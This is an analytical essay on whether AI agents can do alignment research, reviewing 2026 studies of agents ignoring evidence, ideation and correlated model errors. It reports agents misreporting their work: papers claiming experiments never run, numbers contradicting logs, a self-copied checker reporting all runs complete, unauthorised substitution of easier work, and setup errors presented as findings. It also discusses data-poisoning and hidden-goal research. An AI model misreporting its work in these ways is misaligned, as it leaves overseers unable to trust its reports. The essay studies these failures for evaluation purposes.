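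Noticing becomes more important, because experiments can produce far more text than anyone will read. Someone who reads ten answers will usually miss a behaviour that occurs in 5% of answers. The advantage of speed shrinks when answering a question requires training a large model, as it did with the goblins in GPT-5.5.

Unlike Dunbar's biologists, alignment researchers can also repeat an experiment exactly by rerunning the code. They can rule out many slips within an hour, so an anomaly deserves serious attention sooner, and they have less need for analogies that help repair an experiment. But an exact rerun repeats any bug in the code. To learn whether a result generalizes, researchers have to change something, such as the model or the data.

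Rerunning an experiment does not always give the same result. Evans says that training the same model repeatedly on the same data produces varying amounts of misalignment. Rumbelow and Watkins got different answers to identical prompts at a setting that should have made the output constant, and by 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, so the original behaviour was no longer there to study. Disagreement is still useful, though it will more often be about what a result means than whether it happened.

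### Questions that experiments cannot yet settle

None of the four histories is about conceptual research, so they offer no direct evidence about what it requires. They do show that conceptual work can miss a lot. For example, Evans knows of no theory or argument that predicted emergent misalignment.

One conceptual question that no experiment has settled is whether a language model has goals of its own behind the characters it plays. If it does, Evans suggests, studying the characters could be like studying the roles an opponent's secret agents play while learning nothing about the opponent. The analogy illustrates the worry but is not evidence for it. Evans guesses that current models have little agency apart from their characters.

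Anomalies matter less in theoretical alignment work because there is often no experimental result that could surprise the researcher. The closest equivalent is a counterexample, and the person who made the argument may be the least likely to think of one. Analogy and disagreement therefore matter more than they do in experimental work. Disagreement matters most, since researchers may keep relying on a weak analogy until somebody objects to it.

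### Measuring alignment through proxies

Biologists also use indirect measurements, but they can often check them against something observable, such as whether an animal falls ill. Alignment researchers often can't check their proxies this way. The model's refusal of the napalm request is a small example of a misleading proxy, because it made the model look better aligned than it was.

A second opinion is especially valuable when one measurement fits several explanations. Researchers at OpenAI describe training a model to believe that the program grading its code favors a certain style. If the model then adopts the style, it may be seeking a high grade, it may have inferred that the user wants that style, or the training may simply have brought the style to mind. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers set up a conflict between what the grader favors and what another authority,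 such as the user, wants, and look at which the model follows. Designing such a test requires someone to think of the rival explanations first.

Proxies also make anomalies harder to notice. Evans's group trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with a few seafood recipes that contained something poisonous. The model gave sensible advice when asked how to make money quickly, but when the question was about the maritime industry, it suggested something like stealing cargo from ships. A normal set of test questions would probably miss this because it would not mention the sea. Evans thinks that methods for looking inside a model do not yet work well enough to replace such questions. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that auditing models for alignment was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*,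 2026).

Analogies can suggest what to test for, but comparisons with people are risky. In another of the group's experiments, a model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect was much stronger when both models derived from the same original model. Evans says that a person who came to love owls would probably not choose different numbers. A researcher reasoning only from human psychology would therefore have had no reason to run the experiment.

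## Tests of whether AI research agents act on unexpected evidence

Each of the four alignment findings began when a researcher noticed something odd and followed it up, for example by asking another question or counting how often a word appeared. An AI agent could fail at either step, by overlooking the odd result or by mentioning it in its notes and carrying on as before. A reviewer is more likely to miss the second failure, because the notes look careful.

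Researchers tested both steps in 2026, mostly with tasks from biology, chemistry and physics. The two earliest tests used models that developers have since replaced, so the results from October and November deserve more weight.

### A missing gene and an unchanged answer

Many benchmarks for research agents supply a dataset and a question, and then compare the agent's answer with a key. A correct answer does not show that the agent got it from the data, since it may have known the answer already. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, separated these possibilities by editing the data. They took 18 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called BAISBench, whose datasets record how active each gene is in each of many cells. For each question they made three altered versions of the files:

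- In one, they kept the evidence and only shuffled the cells and genes and renamed identifiers.
- In another, they withdrew the evidence for the correct answer, for instance by deleting a gene.
- In the last, they reversed the evidence, so that the data supported a different option.

They checked every edit with a statistic they had chosen in advance, and ran the same agents on every version with the same prompt.

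One question asks which gene researchers used as a marker to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the correct answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data file. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that PECAM1 was missing from the dataset's list of genes, but answered PECAM1 anyway because it was "the only option left". The other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types, so a model can rule them out from memory. Zhang and Li call it noticing without acting when an agent detects a change in the data but gives the same answer.

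Several models answered this question, for a total of 16 runs on each version of the data. They answered PECAM1 in all 16 runs with the original file and in all 16 after the deletion. In three of the runs after the deletion, all by Claude Haiku 4.5, the model also stated that the data could not support an answer. In the other 13, the models rated the data as partly supporting an answer about a gene that the file no longer contained.

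Zhang and Li reversed the evidence by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, which made PAX7 look like the endothelial marker. Five runs switched to PAX7 and 11 kept PECAM1. The benchmark gave full marks to the 11 and none to the five that followed the data.

Zhang and Li summarise such results as evidence-grounded accuracy. A run counts only if the agent answers correctly with the original data, changes its answer or flags the problem when the evidence is missing, and switches its answer when the evidence supports a different one. For the PECAM1 question, ordinary accuracy is 16/16 and evidence-grounded accuracy is 3/16, or 19%. The table gives percentages for all 18 questions.

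| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Follows reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

On average, the three Claude models answered 95% of questions correctly with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Chance variation does not explain the difference, because answers changed no more often after a harmless edit than when Zhang and Li reran an agent without edits. When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer.

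Haiku, the least accurate of the five models, has the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead comes from runs in which it changed its answer after a deletion without mentioning that anything was missing. If only runs that flag the missing evidence are counted, every model scores between 17% and 28%. Five models are too few to show whether more capable models generally follow the data less.

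Keeping the original answer is also more defensible than these figures suggest. The question is which marker researchers used, and the answer is still PECAM1 whatever an altered file contains. A biologist who found PAX7 active in blood vessels would probably suspect that someone had mixed up the labels. Failing to mention the conflict is harder to defend. Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might distrust such data but point out that most runs that kept the answer never mentioned a conflict. The agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of different cell types, only slightly more often (67% of runs, against 61% overall).

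The multiple-choice format also contributed to the problem. When Zhang and Li added an "insufficient data" option, agents chose the original answer less than half as often after a deletion, and their accuracy on intact data did not change. The option did not help with reversed evidence, because those data do support an answer.

### Knowledge that competes with the data

An agent may ignore data because it cannot analyse them or because it already believes something else. To find out which, Zhang and Li took ten of the questions about genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, in both the data and the question. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, which is close to chance, while accuracy with data barely changed, so the agents were able to do the analysis. When they could not recognise the genes, they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs instead of 58%, and their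 evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%.

The codes also removed other hints that gene names give about the data, so competition from memory may not be the whole explanation. Still, that explanation fits the results on four problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, which used synthetic genetic data and so gave a model little to remember. The agents' answers followed the altered data about as often as repeated runs on unchanged data agreed with each other. But the answers were often wrong. Opus 5.5 solved 42% of these problems and Haiku solved none, so the agents' weak point there was analysis.

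How much this matters for alignment research probably depends on what a model has read about the question. Nobody had predicted emergent misalignment, so an agent running that experiment would have had no published answer to rely on. But an agent checking whether a well-known safety technique works on a new model may have read dozens of papers in which the technique worked. If later papers dropped the original qualifications, as Latour and Woolgar observed in biology, the agent's expectation will be stronger than the evidence justifies. Researchers could test for this by hiding the names of the technique and the models from the agent.

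Zhang and Li also examined the scoring by calculating how often runs that followed reversed evidence scored higher than runs that ignored it. A good scoring method would give a figure near 1. The benchmark's own scoring gave 0.11. AI judges that read a condensed record of the analysis did no better, at 0.12 for Opus 5.5 and 0.10 for GPT-5.6 Sol, because they also had the original key and marked against it. When Zhang and Li told the judges that matching the key was not enough, the figures rose to 0.83 and 0.73.

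This is also a problem for training, because developers who reward agents for reaching a known answer also reward agents that recall the answer and disregard the data. The habit would do no harm on the training tasks, where the known answer is correct, and would show up only when the agent worked on a question whose expected answer was wrong.

The agents' ratings of their own evidence were more informative than their answers. After a reversal, agents claimed full support from the data in only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer, compared with 84% of the runs that switched. These ratings would have given a reviewer reason to question many of the unchanged answers.

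### Papers that do not match the experiments

In real research nobody supplies four options, and the agent has to decide which experiments to run. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested agents under these conditions in *Into the Unknown*, using 15 open problems. Ten scientists, nearly all with past or present positions at US Department of Energy laboratories, each proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed what a successful follow-up would have to contain. The problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and all need only a computer. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails.

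The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. They could search the internet and had no time limit, and for six of the problems they had eight powerful GPUs. When an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it, up to five times, to review and improve its work. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem, and each paper took about 14 hours on average.

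An AI judge then checked each of the 135 papers, with its code and logs, against three conditions. The work had to be honest (integrity), include everything the task required (completeness) and reach the scientist's goals (sufficiency). No paper met all three, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 its numbers contradicted the recorded results, and in 68 it claimed work the agent had not done. In 23, the agent had used held-out data during development.

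The agents differed greatly:

| Agent's model | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity items passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% |
| Six others, including Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 0 | 54–67% |

GPT-6 Astra passed more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 5.5 passed more often than Opus 5, which never passed. These figures will soon be out of date if newer models keep improving at this rate. OpenAI and Anthropic have already released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the successors to their best models in this test.

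The finding that no paper met all three conditions is less informative than it sounds. One failed item was enough to fail a paper, and 128 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. Nobody had attempted these follow-ups, so there is no human result to compare with, and some of the improvements the scientists hoped for may be impossible.

These excuses do not apply to the integrity check, because an agent could pass it by honestly reporting that the method had failed. Even if a paper has to pass just 90% of the integrity items, only 31 of the 135 papers pass, up from 21.

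A more serious concern is that the judge was GPT-6 Astra, the model that ranked first. To check the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the original scientists to review three AI-written papers each, without telling them which agent wrote them. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' assessments of whether a paper had achieved its goal. The rubric covered 94% of the major weaknesses the scientists listed, and the judge agreed on 83% of those. But the papers came from Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the check could not show whether the judge favours papers by its own model. It also tested how well the judge reads papers more than how well it compares them with code and logs, and the integrity results depend on that comparison.

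### How the agents lost track of problems

To learn why the papers failed, Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 submissions. In 58, they found lenient self-verification, where an agent treats a limited check as proof that it has met a broader requirement, or accepts a result despite contrary evidence. In 34, they found insufficient backtracking, where an agent recognises that it has missed a requirement but only writes this down or settles for a poorer solution, without trying to fix the problem. In 21, an agent replaced the required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

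In one example of lenient checking, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its program for launching the experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, and copied the list of experiments from the first. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent trusted this checker in later reviews. It would have found the missing runs if it had compared the results with the original plan.

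More frequent reviews do not help if they all rely on the same faulty list. A colleague who had seen only the plan might still have made the same mistake, but could not have copied it from the code.

The example of insufficient backtracking is less clear-cut. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method beat the existing one when fitted to 80% of the data but did worse when fitted to all of it. After trying many times to improve the method, it acknowledged that the method also missed an efficiency target and performed worse on all three materials chosen to test transfer. It then wrote the paper and included these shortcomings. Lee and colleagues class this as a failure because the task was to reach the goal. They add that the problem is the decision to stop, not the negative result, which can be a proper scientific finding.

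An honest report that an alignment method does not work would often be useful because a developer can act on it, whereas a false statement that all planned tests have run could end up in a safety assessment. The 34 cases of insufficient backtracking therefore probably include some that would do little harm and some that would leave a team with a worse method than it could have had.

More time does not seem to solve these problems by itself. Lee and colleagues compared papers by the same agent and found no clear relation between how long the agent had worked and how many rubric items the paper passed. But an agent may work longer on harder problems, which could hide a benefit of extra time.

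### Mistakes in the set-up reported as findings

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, runs the test closest to alignment research. It gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these standards on average.

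In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment to measure what other models could do. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It noticed the missing answers but presented them as a key finding about the models' abilities.

The molecular biologists whom Dunbar and his colleagues recorded, by contrast, usually suspected the method first and took a surprise more seriously once it had recurred. Repetition alone would not have exposed GPT-6 Astra's error, because the same limit would have cut off the answers again. The agent would have had to suspect the limit and change it.

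The same mistake could make a model look safer than it is. Suppose an agent tests whether a model will help with a dangerous request and counts any run without an answer as a refusal. If the output limit is so low that it cuts runs off before the model answers, the agent will report a high refusal rate for a model that was about to comply.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard.

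Epoch's tasks include graphic design and other work as well as research, so the results don't measure how models handle surprises. Epoch has also handed part of one job, making basic charts, to Fable 5.1 because it usually gets them right on the first try.

In a separate Epoch test, agents had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Owen and Bye's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", suggests that agents overstate their results in machine-learning research too.

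### Planted false results

Another way to test whether agents notice a bad result is to plant one. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) breaks each of 30 neuroscience papers down into a tree of questions, studies and results. An agent proposes a question and a study, receives a result, and then chooses whether to repeat the study, move to a new question or draw a conclusion. With a set probability, the program returns a plausible but false result instead of the real one. Cui counted a false result as caught if the agent immediately asked to repeat the study.

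The models were o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. When Cui showed them the false results on their own and asked whether each was scientifically valid, many were right only about half the time. They sometimes caught fewer during the longer task. Cui attributes this drop to "cognitive tunneling", in which an agent that has to follow a long investigation and plan its next step pays less attention to whether the latest result is believable.

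The comparison does not establish this, because a model can also catch fewer false results if it becomes less likely to repeat any study. Within the task, the agents could tell false results from true ones to some extent, since they asked to repeat false results much more often and rarely repeated true ones. Cui does not report how many true results the models would have rejected in isolation.

A hypothetical model might reject half of all results, true or false, when it judges them in isolation. It would catch 50% of false results but could not tell them from true ones. If the same model repeated the studies behind 30% of false results and 2% of true ones during the task, it would catch fewer false results but distinguish them from true ones much better. Its problem would be that it requires too much evidence before repeating a study, which clearer instructions might fix.

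Cui's definition of catching a result is also narrow, because an agent that moved on and later discounted the false result would count as having missed it. The biologists and astronomers in the recordings often came back to a surprise later.

### Evidence that agents gather and never use

The largest of these studies, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown chemicals. It also used the oldest models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since superseded.

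To study the agents' reasoning, they took 626 traces, records of everything an agent wrote and did during a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each step a label, such as hypothesis, test, evidence or judgement, and linked related steps. In 68% of traces, the agent gathered evidence and went on without using it (evidence non-uptake), so no link led from that evidence to a later step. In 26%, the agent revised a hypothesis after finding evidence against it.

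In one trace, an agent had to work out the structure of a molecule. It requested a list of molecules with the right chemical formula and received 20, including the correct one. It then ignored the list and guessed one structure after another.

In another trace, the agent noticed evidence against its hypothesis but did not act on it. The agent suspected that a compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum such a compound would produce. One signal came from six hydrogen atoms in the simulation but from three in the measured spectrum. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester". It later attributed the discrepancy to errors in the simulation, without any evidence of such errors, and gave isopropyl ester as its final answer.

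The percentages are harder to interpret than the examples. A trace shows non-uptake if the agent left even one piece of evidence unused, and agents that gather more evidence have more chances to do so. The results for individual models suggest that this matters:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
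| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Claude was the strongest of the three models and revised its hypotheses most often, yet it also left evidence unused in the largest share of traces. Agents left evidence unused more often in routine tasks (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), perhaps because much of the output in routine work, such as a list of files, needs no follow-up. The traces used to calculate the 26% revision rate include some in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. The share of traces with an unresolved contradiction is a better measure of bad reasoning, and it is much lower than the 68% with unused evidence.

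The labels are a further source of uncertainty because one of the three models under test produced them. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of its labels. But checking existing labels reveals wrong labels more readily than missing ones, and non-uptake is defined as a missing link. The model also read the traces in short sections, so it may have overlooked cases where an agent used evidence much later.

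Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds will not fix these habits. A scaffold is the program around a model that prompts it, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. In their statistical analysis of which tasks agents solved, the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. They also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. This helped with routine tasks, but on tasks that required hypotheses, agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution.

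This is good evidence that the choice between the two scaffolds tested made little difference to success. It is weaker evidence about whether scaffolds affect how agents use what they find, because all 626 labelled traces came from one of the two. Both scaffolds were also simple, with no second agent to criticise the work. A scaffold designed to make agents act on their results, for instance by having them record their beliefs before and after each experiment, could still have an effect.

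### How people would compare

None of these studies gave human scientists the same tasks or coded their reasoning in the same way, so they show that agents often neglect evidence but not that agents do so more than people. Ríos-García and colleagues say that the agents they tested lack the patterns that characterise scientific reasoning, but they take those patterns largely from philosophers' accounts of how science should work.

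If a trace counts as flawed whenever it contains one unused result, a week of almost any biologist's work would probably count as flawed too. Dunbar's biologists did not follow up many surprising results, especially early in a project, but they often had a reason to move on, such as a procedure that did not yet work reliably. A study of agents would also need to record why agents set results aside and check whether those results mattered.

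The agents in these tests also worked alone, whereas Dunbar's biologists had colleagues who questioned them about their surprising results. An agent's finished paper may be closest to a human's first draft that nobody else has read. Into the Unknown gave the agents several chances to review their work, but each agent reviewed its own.

The agents compare least favourably with scientists on false reports. Half of the papers in Into the Unknown claimed work that the agent had not done. Dunbar's laboratory recordings provide no comparable figure, because he did not check what scientists said against what they had done. But colleagues would stop trusting a researcher who regularly described experiments that never took place, and would check everything that researcher wrote. Supervisors of research agents have reason to check everything the agents write, at least until newer models consistently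 pass such checks.

Comparing people with agents directly would not be difficult. Biologists could answer Zhang and Li's questions using the same altered files, with the gene names visible to some of them and hidden from the others. A version for alignment research could swap the labels on two sets of transcripts, so that the model with safety training appeared to behave worse than the one without it. Researchers could then count how many people and agents followed the data, how many suspected a mistake in the labels, and how many reported the expected result without comment.

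## Tests of new ideas, analogies and disagreement among AI models

Besides following up surprises, the scientists in the recordings compared their problems with similar cases and corrected each other's conclusions. The biologists Dunbar studied drew nearly all their analogies from within biology. Language models should be good at near analogies like these, because they are trained on more text about the neighbouring topics in any field than a researcher could read. It is harder to predict how well they will draw distant analogies. It is also harder to predict how useful disagreement among models will be, because models trained on much the same text may produce the same ideas.

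### Finding and using comparisons

Tests with short stories fit this expectation. According to *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026), models did as well as people when analogous stories also resembled each other on the surface, but often did worse than random guessing when the stories lacked that resemblance. In *ARCANA*, Chen and Wang (2026) had models apply ideas from the physical world to abstract grid puzzles, and concluded that distant analogies remain an open problem.

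People also do badly at spotting analogies that an experimenter has chosen and do better when they produce their own. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) tested how people and models produce analogies. They asked 140 people and seven models to invent features for everyday products such as a backpack, starting from either an unmet need or a randomly chosen source such as a cactus. A random source made people's ideas more original. The models' ideas were more original than people's on average, but only the highest-rated models gained from a source, and only when it was remote enough from the product. People tended to borrow surface features of the source, while models borrowed its structure or function, which is usually the useful part of an analogy. However, the participants were members of the public, and experts rely on structure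 more than novices do.

Liu and colleagues supplied the source in that experiment, but a researcher has to find it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarCatalyst*, asked 184 lead authors of recent computer science papers which earlier papers had helped their project or could have. They gave AI systems each project's initial research question and had them look for those earlier papers among 191,000. The best search program put 48% of them in its top 20 results. Agents that could call a search program repeatedly did no better. An agent built on Claude Fable 5.1 found 51%, although its training data may have included the finished projects.

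The helpful papers were no more similar to the question than related papers the authors had rejected. So similar wording seems to be a much poorer guide than the similar gene sequences Dunbar's biologists searched for.

The scores may be too low, because the authors judged only a list of candidates that software had assembled, so a system got no credit for finding a helpful paper that was not on it. No human took the test. *ResearchBench* (2025) gives a more favourable result. Models did well at picking inspirations from other disciplines out of a prepared set that included decoys, but recognising a useful paper on a list is probably much easier than finding it in a library.

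Explicit instructions can make models search more widely for solutions. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) had three models list the objects in a biomedical problem and the relations between them, find another field with the same relations, and look for a solution there. An AI judge rated 50–69% of the resulting solutions as novel, depending on the model. The figure was 22–38% when the models were told only to look in other fields, and 2–9% when they were not told to do so.

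Shen, Druckmann and Zou also tested four of the ideas. One came from chess, where the value of a piece depends on its position on the board. The effect of a short pattern in a strand of DNA or RNA similarly depends on its position in the strand. Adding tables of position values to a simple statistical model improved its predictions in 11 of 12 comparisons. But they picked one promising idea per problem and did not test rival ideas found without analogies. The four successes therefore do not show how often the method works or whether one of those rival ideas would have done as well.

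Without such a procedure, models repeat themselves. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for ten diverse analogies to a sentence. Each model's analogies fell into about two distinct groups on average. Methods for increasing variety tended to lower quality.

### Ideas that researchers carried out

A novel idea may still fail when someone tries it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing and randomly assigned each an idea, 19 from human experts and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out their idea and writing a short paper on it. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the papers. Si and colleagues compared these scores with those other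 reviewers had given the ideas alone. The table shows the averages on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

After someone had tried the ideas, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure. It is less clear that the AI ideas ended up worse, because the final differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The model is also two years old. For most measures, reviewers' initial scores for an idea were only weakly related to its scores after someone had tried it, and this result will probably outlast the comparison between AI and human ideas. It is a problem for conceptual alignment research, where nobody may be able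 to try an idea before relying on it.

When a program can score the results, a developer can test every idea. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas for training language models and ran the experiments. The best of the 50 could beat the existing method, but the highest of 50 scores partly reflects luck. A held-out test would be needed to see how much of the gain is real. Training a model to maximise such scores can also narrow its ideas to a few kinds, according to *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026).

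### How widely the ideas range

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, measured idea diversity, meaning how widely a set of proposals spreads over different kinds. They took 11,683 published papers, reconstructed the earlier work behind each one, and gave models the titles and abstracts of that earlier work. They then sorted the models' ideas and the published ones into seven kinds of motivation, and calculated the normalised Shannon entropy

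H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₇ log p₇) / log 7

where p₁ to p₇ are the shares of the seven kinds. H is 1 if all kinds are equally common and 0 if every idea is of the same kind. It was 0.93 for the human ideas and between 0.55 and 0.76 for those of nine models.

Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to bridge separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it told the models to look for gaps across several papers, but Chen and colleagues report that other wordings made little difference. Extended reasoning made the imbalance worse in both models they tested with it.

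Humans more often proposed a small, precise change. The main step was to replace one component in 9% of human ideas, compared with 1% of ideas from the two models that Chen and colleagues examined closely. Alignment research needs such changes, for example to narrow down the cause of emergent misalignment.

Papers from selective conferences and journals overrepresent good human ideas, since reviewers have already rejected many dull ones. An unusual idea from a model could also be a good one that people have overlooked. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *IdeaTaste* by having six models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature published no later than 2025 and comparing them with papers from 2026. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared.

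The proposals also matched the later papers only 18% as well as those papers matched each other. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because human researchers in 2026 could react to each other's results and to new models, while the agents could not. The agents often identified the same problems as the human researchers but seldom proposed the same concrete approach.

AI-written economics papers show a similar weakness. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares them with human-written ones and attributes 29% of the difference in quality to execution and the rest to ideas.

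### New constructions in mathematics

AI models can have new ideas. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and guessed that the number grows barely faster than n. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, describes how the model constructed sets of points with about n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is roughly 10⁻³⁸. Even this tiny excess refutes the conjecture, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. The model used algebraic number theory, which Quanta Magazine calls a distant branch of mathematics, and found a connection that specialists in the problem had missed for 80 years.

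In October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states, roughly, that even if some solution satisfies nearly all the constraints, finding one that satisfies more than a tiny share can be intractable. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three researchers, led by Dor Minzer, rushed out their own partial result after hearing rumours of the proof.

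Proofs in this area rely on codes that write a value as a long string, so that checking a few positions can detect errors. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called the paper impossible to read without AI help, her husband reports in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). A certificate in the proof-checking language Lean confirms the result, but apparently no human yet understood the argument when Aaronson wrote.

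The reported successes are a selection from a larger set of attempts. After OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. But one correct proof is enough to show a model can produce a new construction. The tests of research ideas mostly used smaller or older models than the unreleased one behind the October proofs, so they may underestimate what the best models can now do.

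### Why a checker makes such a difference

A proof checker lets a developer get correct proofs from a model that is nearly always wrong. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, 30,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and the checker will find it. Now suppose the attempts are arguments that an alignment method is safe, and a human reviewer accepts every sound one but also 5% of the unsound ones. The reviewer will accept about three sound arguments and 1,500 unsound ones, and has no way to tell them apart.

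*OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that not all the results in the October release had Lean versions, and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and corrected 14 because of sign errors, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). This is a mild case because mathematicians can eventually settle such errors, whereas reviewers of conceptual alignment research may disagree about whether there is an error at all.

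People had also stated the conjecture precisely before the model began. Much of alignment research consists of working out what to prove or measure, and a flawless proof would give no protection if it used the wrong definition of safety. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that models lack originality, but much weaker evidence about whether a developer could recognise a model's good ideas on a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

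### Why ten copies are not ten colleagues

When no program can check the work, research groups rely on other people to find mistakes. Suppose ten colleagues each miss 30% of the flaws in experimental plans, independently of one another. The chance that all ten miss a given flaw is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Now suppose ten copies of an AI model all miss the same 30% of flaws, because the model never learned what is wrong with such plans. The chance that all ten miss a given flaw is still 30%, so approval from all ten is no better evidence that a plan is sound than approval from one.

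Real groups fall between these extremes. Copies differ somewhat because a model chooses its words partly at random, and human colleagues share blind spots from their training. If n forecasters are equally accurate and r is the average correlation between their errors, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. At that level, ten models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people, and at 0.2 ten people are worth 3.6.

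The contrast is probably exaggerated. All forecasters are wrong together when something unpredictable happens, so two people who independently give every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors. The human range comes from earlier research that may have used more predictable questions.

Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, because researchers can check whether models that fail choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that they did so 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A reviewer can therefore use disagreement between models to choose which questions to examine, even when a vote gives the wrong answer.

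Using models from several companies helps less than one might hope, because they can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. That trend may partly reflect mistakes in the answer keys, since accurate models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Otherwise, correlated errors could become a bigger problem as models improve.

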